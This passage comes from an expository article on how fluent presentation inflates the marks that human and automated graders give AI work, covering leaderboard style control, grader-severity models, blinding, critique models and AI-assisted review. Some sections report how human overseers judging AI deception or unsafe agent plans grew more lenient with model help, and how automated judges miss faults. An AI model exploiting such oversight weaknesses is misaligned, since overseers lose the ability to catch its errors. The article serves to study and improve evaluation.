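They then analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from an earlier release of the site's data. Adjusting for formatting alone changed the ratings little (the old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.985), though GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When they also adjusted for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 models moved by at least ten places and GPT-5.3 rose by 43. A model's adjusted rank therefore depends heavily on what the analyst counts as style.

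The coefficients also differ between groups of voters. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the coefficient was 0.223 for bold text and 0.169 for length. In their second round, which followed within weeks, bold text had no measurable effect and the coefficient for length was 0.394. Each round had only about a thousand usable votes, so some of the change may be chance. Even so, an evaluator would be unwise to use coefficients from someone else's leaderboard.

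Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found an equally strong preference for length on its own leaderboard. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth, but it stayed ninth when all the adjustments were applied together.

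Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and adjusting for tone, emoji and formatting lowered the standing of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time. Arena suggests this is because some people ask a chatbot to insult them. In those chats, adjusting for tone also removes credit for doing what the user asked.

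### Removing too much

The same problem affects length. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains something useful that the shorter one lacks, and β combines the two. Suppose voters in the earlier example don't care about length, but A's longer answers tend to include more of what people need. The regression would still give a β of 0.6, and the adjustment would still cut A's win rate from 65 to 55 percent, although A had earned all 65. If half of β came from useful content, the right figure would be about 60 percent, but the votes can't show how much of β came from useful content.

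Giving each model its own strength doesn't solve this, because it only accounts for how good each model is on average, and a model's longer answers may also be better than its shorter ones. Li and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced the method that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Even when ratings are adjusted for style, it can be hard to tell why longer answers do better, as one chatbot in Huang and colleagues' study shows. They had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then gave the agents people's votes and let them train further. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, with a median answer of 61 tokens. In the second round its median answer was 508 tokens, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below that of a reference model, NVIDIA's own version of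 the chatbot, to 35 points below. If the extra length had been only polish, and the adjustment had worked perfectly, the rating should hardly have moved. The longer answers probably contained more useful material, but the training may have improved them in other ways, or the adjustment may not fit such an extreme change in length.

The top of that ranking shows how much style control can change the result. In the second round, NVIDIA's chatbot led the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 1,134 points to 1,041 without style control, but they were roughly level with it, at 1,054 and 1,061. In a separate set of 65 direct comparisons, some of which used web search, voters chose NVIDIA's chatbot 39 times and the other 18 times. Voters plainly preferred NVIDIA's answers, but whether its chatbot was better depends on whether the length and formatting of those answers helped the reader.

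Scale AI's adjustment includes loading time because its users preferred answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suggests that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, an explanation similar to the signalling account of trust in polish. But models that reason longer before answering are also slower, and they did better on difficult questions in Scale AI's data. Adjusting for loading time could therefore remove some of the credit they deserve for better answers.

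An evaluation can check whether its ranking agrees better with tests of ability before or after adjusting for style. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with seven benchmarks. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation with Compar:IA's ranking across 38 models was 0.717 without adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though every difference was small enough to be chance. So there is no sign that style control brings the ranking closer to measured ability. But the comparison is of little use for judging the biggest shifts, because the index had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Benchmarks also test different skills from the ones people want in a chat.

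An adjustment can also remove too little, since it covers only what the analyst measured. Counting headers doesn't capture smooth transitions or a reassuring opening. Some measures are ambiguous. In Zilinskas and colleagues' full analysis, answers with a more varied vocabulary had clearly better odds of winning, more so than answers with more bold text. That variety could reflect elegant writing or the technical terms that a specific answer needs.

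Zilinskas and colleagues also found that formatting mattered less in longer conversations. When people voted after one exchange, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30.1 percent higher odds of winning. After two or more exchanges, its odds were 7.4 percent higher. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But people choose whether to continue a chat, so the difference may instead reflect different questions or more patient users in the longer ones.

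A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. A leaderboard could show the same answer with its formatting to some voters and as plain text to others, chosen at random. The difference in win rates would be the effect of formatting itself. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run such trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them in 2026. Until such trials are run, they recommend that leaderboards publish both rankings, so that readers can at least see how much a model's position depends on style.

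### Allowing for strict and lenient graders

Marks out of ten raise a problem that pairwise votes mostly avoid, because some graders are stricter than others. If the strict ones happen to get the rough reports, polish will seem to raise marks even if nobody cares about it. The many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use to correct for unequal severity, can also include a term for how each grader treats each source:

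ln [P(mark k) / P(mark k − 1)] = quality of the report − severity of the grader − difficulty of step k + leniency of this grader towards this source

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that a report gets a certain mark rather than the one below. Each step has its own difficulty because it may be harder to go from eight to nine than from five to six. Fitting the model gives each report a quality score and each grader a severity, plus a separate figure for how much softer or harsher she is with a particular kind of report, such as those by AI. If the logistics expert has a severity of 0.4 and a leniency towards AI reports of 0.6, she is stricter than average with most reports but slightly softer than average with those by AI. The model only works if graders overlap. If two graders have no reports in common, and no chain of colleagues with shared reports connects them, there is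 no way to tell from the data whether low marks come from a strict grader or a bad batch of reports.

The source term compares graders only with one another, so it can't detect a preference they all share. Suppose one grader adds 1.5 to polished AI reports and another adds 0.5. The model will estimate leniencies of +0.5 and −0.5 and count the 1.0 they share as report quality. If both graders add 1.0, the model will estimate both leniencies as zero. To detect a shared preference, the evaluator has to add what amounts to a factorial test. The data must include rough and polished copies of the same report, and the model must give both copies the same quality, with a separate term for polish.

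The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has developed a more flexible approach. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use Bayesian regression to compare models and examine the graders in one analysis. A version for marks out of ten is:

φ = average + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

Here φ is a report's position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. Cutpoints divide that scale into the ten possible marks. The analysis estimates the cutpoints too, so the step from eight to nine can again be wider than the step from five to six. The grader effect shows which graders are lenient, and the grader-by-model effect can show, for instance, whether an automated grader favours answers from its own family of models.

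For pairwise choices, Dubois and colleagues add the difference in length between the two answers and let each grader respond to it differently:

ln [P(first wins) / P(second wins)] = average + effect of the pair of models + effect of the grader + length slope of the grader × difference in length

The analysis assumes that the graders' slopes follow a common bell curve and estimates its centre and spread. A grader who has given only a few marks then gets an estimate close to the group's average, so a handful of odd choices doesn't make that grader look extreme. The analysis treats severity the same way, grouping people and automated graders separately. It gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single figure. An evaluator could replace length with any measure of polish. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* notes that the approach also works for pass-or-fail verdicts and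 counts of mistakes, so it can handle the results of a test with planted errors.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the approach with a fictional researcher who marks 100 answers. Because the data are simulated, the examples show how to use the method but not how biased real graders are. The simulated automated grader's positive length slope also doesn't establish, as they conclude, that it prefers longer answers regardless of quality. Their formula has a term for each pair of models but none for the quality of each answer, so the slope could include the effect of useful content, as β does in style control. Comparing graders who judged the same pairs is more informative. If the automated grader's slope is much steeper than a person's, differences between the answers can't explain the gap, though the comparison doesn't show which grader gives length the right weight.

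### Choosing a method

A factorial test suits an evaluator who can edit the work before anyone marks it, and is the only one of these methods that directly measures how polish affects marks. If the concern is that graders will let serious faults through, it is more useful to plant errors in some reports and mix in sound ones. The two methods combine well because the four versions in a factorial test already include flawed and sound work. A leaderboard that has a large archive of votes but no control over the answers can use style control to see how sensitive its rankings are to style. Severity models suit panels where several graders mark overlapping sets of reports, as in an exam board or a grant competition.

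Many evaluations instead report how well their graders agreed, but low agreement can be less serious than it looks. In one simulation by Dubois and colleagues, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, mainly because the automated graders consistently gave lower marks than the human graders. Removing the average differences between graders raised agreement substantially.

High agreement between graders doesn't rule out a bias they all share, because a shared bias can itself raise agreement. Suppose that differences in substance contribute a variance of 1 to the marks and each grader's noise contributes 0.5. Two graders' marks then have a correlation of 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Now suppose both graders also reward polish, which varies independently of substance and adds another 0.5 to the variance. The correlation between their marks rises to 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, while the correlation of each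 grader's marks with substance falls from 0.82 to 0.71.

More graders don't help much either. The average mark of ten such graders has a correlation of only 0.80 with substance, compared with 0.98 if they didn't share the preference for polish. Averaging cancels the noise that differs between graders, but not the preference they share. If ten experts all give the fluent warehouse memo about 6.4, finding out that it deserves 5.4 requires something besides their opinions, such as a roughly written version of the same memo or somebody who has read the lease.

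## Which changes to the grading process reduce the bias?

To reduce the bias, the retailer has to change what the expert graders see or what they do before they give a mark. Adding graders won't help if they all favor polished work.

### Hiding the source

Blinded grading removes the label effect as long as graders can't guess the source, but it doesn't reduce the effect of polish. It can even make a mark less accurate. In the earlier example, the expert lowered the fluent memo's mark from 6.4 to 6.0 after learning that a model wrote it, which happened to bring it closer to the 5.4 it deserved. Blinding would have kept the mark at 6.4. Blinding is still worthwhile, because the same penalty would have lowered the mark of a sound memo by a model just as much.

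*Is it Cake or is it AI?* gathered 34 estimates of how accurately people tell AI content from human work. Of the 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. One came from a small study of chat conversations, where people warned that their partner might be an AI were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those not warned.

Working graders may find it easier to guess which texts are AI-written than these results suggest. The review based its margins of error on the number of raters, so a study with two raters could never show accuracy clearly above chance, however many texts they read. The two raters in one such study identified AI-written application statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy. Professional graders may also read hundreds of texts by the same few models, and the screeners in Ghana apparently learned to recognise AI writing as they worked.

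Evaluators can check whether blinding worked by asking graders, after marking, to guess the source of each piece of work. If graders guess correctly more often than chance would predict, the blinding was incomplete. Wrong guesses are also worth recording, because a grader who mistakenly thinks a colleague wrote something may mark it as they would a colleague's work.

Blinding requires more than removing names from files. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which had a language model compare AI and human work on GDPval tasks, also extracted the content of both versions with the same software and balanced the order in which they appeared. But the model saw images of the finished pages, so a better layout could still affect its judgments.

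### Rewriting everything in one style

A more drastic measure is to have a language model rewrite every memo in the same style, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas. If all the memos read equally well, graders can't rank one above another for its polish.

The rewriting may change what the work says. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave three models each essay, an expert's comments on it, and instructions that ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar. They then converted each version into a list of numbers that represents its content, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings.

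The models' revisions moved the essays much further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. The shift was smaller but still considerable when the models had to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, which was supposed to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's point and no longer fits the essay's conclusion that America isn't ready for the cars.

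It is unclear how often this happens, because Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of changed conclusions instead of a rate. The numbers also change with vocabulary, so a large shift doesn't always mean a different argument. All three models were small and cheap. More recent evidence is mixed. The GPT models that Liao and colleagues studied added baseless qualifications when preparing a paragraph for peer review, but not when asked only to polish it. Anyone who uses this remedy should have a person compare each entry's claims before and after, which takes some time.

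The style of the rewrite also affects the marks. If a model makes the rough warehouse memo as fluent as the other one, the expert will probably give both 6.4. The ranking would then be fair, but both marks would be a point too high. Rewriting both memos in a plain style would avoid this inflation. It would also hide any real difference in how usable the originals are, so somebody would have to mark the presentation of the originals separately.

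### Marking accuracy separately, and first

The expert could mark substance and presentation separately and let a spreadsheet combine the marks using the rubric's weights. This solves the problem if her only mistake is giving presentation too much weight. If she gives the fluent memo 5 for substance and 9 for presentation, and the rubric weights presentation at 10%, the combined mark is 5.4.

It doesn't help if a halo effect has already raised her mark for substance, because the total is then 6.4 again. Marking substance first might help a little, but she still has to read the prose to do it. A stronger version has one person mark a bare list of the memo's claims and another mark how well the original reads. Using two graders costs more, and making the list takes work.

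Separate scores help little when graders can't or don't check the facts. Wu and Aji's crowd workers missed major errors even when judging accuracy alone, and Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators merged the criteria on their form.

### Answer keys, source checks and time

An answer key lets graders compare work against known answers instead of judging its quality. If the retailer's lawyer has written down that the memo must include the penalty for ending the lease early, the expert only has to check whether it is there. The graders at Boston Consulting Group had no answer key, and they gave high marks to recommendations that picked the wrong brand.

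Graders don't always give the right mark even when they have a key. The Greek teachers could see which answers were correct but didn't fully correct a wrong suggested mark. The key can also be wrong or too narrow. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a rigid key can give a capable model low scores, for example by rejecting a correct answer in different units. They recommend reporting whether independent experts checked the key.

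Checking sources is slower, so reviewers may want to check a random sample. This works well for papers full of invented references. If 18 of 30 are fake, as in the urology paper that Topaz's team found, a reviewer who checks three at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But most affected papers had only one or two fake references. If two of 50 are fake, checking ten finds at least one only 36 percent of the time. The reviewer also has to read each sampled source, because a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for.

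These changes take time, but extra time alone may not be enough. Atlassian's reviewers spent longer on the polished proposal and still flagged fewer flaws. Neither that experiment nor the study with the headache specialists varied how long graders had, so they don't show how much time graders need.

### Committing to a view before seeing a verdict

When graders also see an automated grader's mark, it matters whether they see it before or after they grade the work themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave them advice, but a quarter of the time the advice was wrong because the AI had missed that ingredient.

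Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to replace.

| | When the AI was wrong | Across all questions |
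|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing made people much better at catching bad advice, but they still did far worse on those questions than people who saw no advice. Performance across all questions barely changed, which suggests that people also followed good advice a little less often. The three designs didn't clearly differ in their effect. People found them more complex than seeing the advice immediately, and tended to catch the most bad advice with the designs they liked least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking.

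These people were choosing food, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about grading. It suggests that the logistics expert should record her own mark before seeing the automated grader's mark of eight. But committing first can make graders reluctant to change their marks. The screeners in Ghana committed first, then mostly kept their own marks when GPT-4's would have led to better selections.

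Committing to a mark also doesn't reduce the effect of polish, since the expert has already read the memo by the time she chooses the mark. Before opening the memo, she could instead list what any plan to close a warehouse must cover. If her list includes the lease, she will probably notice that the memo leaves it out. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

### Making graders answer for their marks

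People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students in a flight simulation made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students used an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the 60 percent aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable.

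The results for professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

None of these experiments involved grading, but what graders are held accountable for also matters there. The expert has a reason to read the lease if the retailer checks whether she found a planted error, but if it checks whether she agrees with the rest of the panel, her safest choice is to give the fluent memo 6.4 like everyone else.

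### Trying the work out

Sometimes graders can avoid judging the text altogether. They can run a program, carry out a plan, or give a proof to a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. Fluent writing can't affect these checks, but they can miss whatever the tests or the formal statement leave out, as they can in training.

Carrying out a plan can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. If the retailer asks its landlord for a termination agreement, the landlord will mention the penalty even if nobody at the retailer has thought of it. Often a first step like this is enough to reveal a fault, and the retailer can still change its mind.

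Full trials take a lot of work. In Si and colleagues' second study, carrying out 43 research ideas took about 4,400 hours in total. No one could do that for every proposal, but a funder might do it for a few to learn how far it can trust its reviewers' scores.

### Questioning the author

Authors who understand their work can usually explain why it is right, while those who pasted it from a chatbot often can't. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has adopted an experimental rule based on this idea for 2027. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers can watch the video whenever they like, but they can't interrupt with a question, and a model could have written the script.

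Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose live questioning for AI companies, where models now write most of the code. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The auditor would study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for up to about 90 minutes. The people being questioned could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them.

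The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions behind it, and know the results well. For each important point, at least one person would have to be able to answer questions. Nobody would have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field knows. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem.

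Auditors couldn't question everyone, so they would take samples. If a share *p* of the company's work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 25 percent of audits would find a failure, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If the rate is 5 percent, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at showing that understanding has broken down across a company, but they will miss most individual failures. Bodkin and colleagues suggest also auditing work that shows signs of little human review.

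Bodkin and colleagues propose this audit but report no trial of it. The audit also tests people's understanding rather than the quality of the work. An analyst could explain every line of the warehouse memo and still have forgotten the lease, which the audit would reveal only if the auditor thought to ask about it. A confident speaker may also impress an auditor, just as fluent prose impresses a grader. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to ignore fluency and repeat answers back to check their own understanding, which may help but won't remove the problem.

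### How OpenAI graded GDPval

The paper on GDPval, a well-known test of AI on professional work, describes the grading in enough detail to compare with these remedies. Experts in the relevant occupation saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional, and had to justify their rankings. In the main comparison, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

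The graders had plenty of time. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the 404 minutes that a professional needed to complete the task. Crowd workers in the experiments on polish spent only a few minutes.

The blinding was weaker because OpenAI removed models' names from the files but left the style and content alone, to keep the work as the model had produced it. Graders could still see em dashes and first-person phrasing, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The paper doesn't report whether graders could guess the source, so it is unclear how much the weaker blinding affected the results.

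Two expert graders agreed 71 percent of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. Agreement would have been 50 percent if they had picked winners by coin toss, and 56 percent if they had chosen at random between a win, a loss and a tie. The experts therefore agreed more often than chance, but this doesn't show whether they were recognizing good analysis or shared a taste for neat slides.

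GPT-5 lost to the human professionals mainly because of its formatting, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. OpenAI then wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares in its PDFs disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also told it to check that its work was correct, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

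Rewarding these repairs isn't necessarily lenient, but the graders gave only one overall verdict, so a reader can't tell how many wins came from better analysis. A separate accuracy score would have made this much clearer.

OpenAI checked how serious GPT-5's failures were by asking other experts to re-examine work that had lost to the human version. They rated about 29 percent of it bad or catastrophic and thought 23 percent was better than the human's. The paper describes no similar check of the work that won, which would include any polished report whose serious mistakes the grader missed.

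### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real freelance projects, such as designing a product or editing a video. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. They knew which work was the AI's, and their training covered common AI mistakes, such as unreadable text in images. This could have made them too harsh, although they had instructions to forgive the AI for any minor flaw that the freelancer's work also had.

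Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project and found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Splitting a mark into parts may therefore give high marks to work that a client can't use. But if graders answer a single question instead, they have to decide for themselves how much presentation counts.

A client's acceptance also doesn't guarantee that the work is accurate. The retailer's manager might accept the AI's fluent warehouse memo because he hasn't read the lease either. The index reduces this risk by showing graders the freelancer's finished work. If the freelancer's memo included the penalty, a grader could see that the AI's memo left it out.

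Graders had a soft limit of 20 minutes and took 11.4 minutes on average, although half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than 11.5 hours. That was probably enough time in 2025, when the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects and many failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

Almost every project failed, so the graders' 94.4 percent agreement doesn't show that they were more reliable than GDPval's graders, who agreed 71 percent of the time. Two graders who each passed 2.5 percent of the projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. When graders compared two AI agents' work, they agreed on 56.9 percent of verdicts, against 33 percent by chance.

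The index's best safeguard was a second check of every AI success, where leniency would show up. The researchers also rechecked 50 random comparisons and found no good AI work that graders had wrongly rejected. Checking every success was easy when there were only a handful, but in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. At that rate, about 95 of the 230 projects used for scoring would need a second check for a single model, and any remaining faults would probably be harder to spot. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

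### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can judge an evaluation's grading only if the report describes how the grading was done. STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what AI developers should publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For written answers graded by people, a report must at minimum give the graders' qualifications and affiliations, describe their instructions, and state whether the grading was blinded and whether agreement between graders was high. For full credit, it must also give the number of graders, how the evaluator recruited them and settled their disagreements, how many graded each answer, and a statistic for their agreement.

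Developers sometimes have a good reason to leave out details. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that published trials of how AI affects people's performance often omit important parts of the method because of safety concerns. STREAM lets a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report.

The standard covers only how grading is reported, so a report could get full credit even if polish badly swayed its graders. It doesn't require reports to state how long graders spent on each answer, although McCaslin and colleagues warn that rushed graders give superficial marks, and their example text mentions an average of eight minutes per question. It also doesn't require reports to state whether graders could guess the source despite the blinding, how many planted errors they caught, or how much presentation affected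 their marks. GDPval's paper already includes much of what the standard requires, but readers still can't tell from it how many of the models' wins depended on presentation.

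## Can AI assistants or automated graders correct the bias?

A language model can read a long lease in seconds without getting bored. The retailer could therefore give its logistics expert an AI assistant that points out problems in the warehouse memo, or have an automated grader mark the memo instead. Either might find the missing lease penalty. But an assistant can also lead the expert to abandon a correct judgement, and an automated grader may also be too lenient on polished text.

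### Critiques written by a model

OpenAI tried an assistant like this on computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that the researchers trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. They paid programmers to put subtle bugs into the code, describe each bug, and rank several critiques of the altered code. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

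CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced programmers who reviewed the same code, although the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. The programmers wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. The test may have understated the models' advantage, because OpenAI had asked for bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

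Programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time when the bugs were ChatGPT's own rather than planted. This is weaker evidence because people may prefer a critique for its style, which McAleese and colleagues give as one of their reasons for planting bugs.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also a false one. The researchers could adjust this tradeoff by changing the length of the critiques, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training.

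Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critique covered more of the serious problems than programmers working alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so the edited critiques had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's but weren't more thorough.

The critiques also exposed faults in mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a grader had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second graders gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have deferred to the critique.

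### Help that made people miss the model's mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help on a wider range of tasks, including answering factual questions and judging whether an AI system was being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan was safe. In total, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items with known answers. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

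Some people worked unaided. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each but no indication of which Sonnet had ranked first. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split each task into parts, filled in the parts where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5 percent without help, 61.7 percent with Sonnet's answers and 64.5 percent with Gemini's subtasks. But Shi and colleagues also calculated two other figures:

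accuracy when the model is wrong = share of the model's wrong items that people get right

accuracy when the model is right = share of the model's right items that people get right

The table shows the results. The last column is a calculation from the study's other figures.

| | All items | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
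| With Sonnet's answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

Sonnet alone got 65.3 percent of the items right. People with its help were 7.3 points more accurate on those items, which adds 4.8 points (0.653 × 7.3) to their overall accuracy. They were 16.1 points less accurate on the other 34.7 percent, which subtracts 5.6 points. The net change is a drop of 0.8 points, so the average alone would suggest that the help made almost no difference.

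If people are there to catch the model's mistakes, losing accuracy when the model is wrong matters more than gaining it when the model is right, because a correct model's answer would have been good enough without them. People judging dangerous plans were right 89.7 percent of the time unaided, but 81.2 and 84.9 percent with the two kinds of help. With either kind, they were more accurate on safe plans, so they seem to have become more lenient.

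Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons, not causal effects. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the people who got help may have differed from those who didn't. But less able people would normally do worse on every kind of item, and the people who got help did better on items the model got right and worse on items it got wrong. Deference to the model explains that pattern more easily. The items were sorted into "right" and "wrong" using answers the models gave in a separate test, sometimes with a web search that the assistants lacked, so the advice people saw could have differed from those answers.

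Sonnet's wrong answers seem to have been persuasive even without a label. In one set of tasks about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. Either people were prone to the same mistakes as Sonnet, or Sonnet gave better-sounding reasons for its wrong answers.

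Gemini's subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

The effect of help also varied between tasks. Both kinds raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions.

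An assistant could instead show evidence without giving a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's conclusion. For the warehouse memo, such an assistant would show the expert the lease's termination clause and let her decide what it means for the plan.

### Proofs that experts had failed

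An automated grader can mark work without a person reading it, so any leniency in the grader directly raises the marks. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured this leniency on university-level mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

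The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. Of the proofs the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro, the least lenient of the seven models, passed 38 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent.

Overall pass rates can hide this leniency. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2 percent of all proofs, the closest of any model to the experts' rate. But it passed 39.6 percent of the proofs the experts had failed, which was partly offset in the overall rate because it also failed 12.3 percent of the proofs they had passed.

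The experts commented on missing assumptions and broken steps, whereas the models often gave credit for persuasive structure. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were weak, at about 0.16 and 0.17, and denser notation may partly reflect a more detailed proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks showed no such pattern.

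Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised advanced theorems used without a derivation. The correlation between its marks and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67. The researchers conclude that more detailed instructions have diminishing returns. But the experts had marked with the original rubric, so there was little reason to expect the stricter one to bring the model's marks closer to theirs. The result is better evidence that the new rule had little effect on GPT-5.2 Pro's marking than that no rubric could help.

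### Planted errors in papers and patient records

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then had models and two commercial tools review the papers. GPT-5.5 did best and caught 71 errors. The worst system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about having reported every measure, and no system flagged either deletion. The missing lease penalty is also an omission, so an automated grader might be least useful for this kind of error.

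Litvak didn't measure false alarms. In the run that caught 71 planted errors, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may identify real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked. The 11 systems in the published results made 3,641 comments in total, so an editor who pooled them would have about 364 to read per paper, including duplicates. Another language model matched comments to planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of the results.

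Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did measure false alarms. In this study, AI agents worked in a simulated hospital record system on tasks such as ordering potassium for a patient. Ghafouri took correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. Six models graded the correct and faulty versions separately, and each got a score:

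discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A model that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about 0 and flagged more than half of the correct runs. Many errors didn't change the answer, so no grader could have detected them from the answer alone. When the models could see the agent's actions and reasoning and the record system's responses, their average score rose to 0.75. An automated grader that sees only the warehouse memo has a similar problem to the models that saw only the answer, because it can't compare the memo with the lease.

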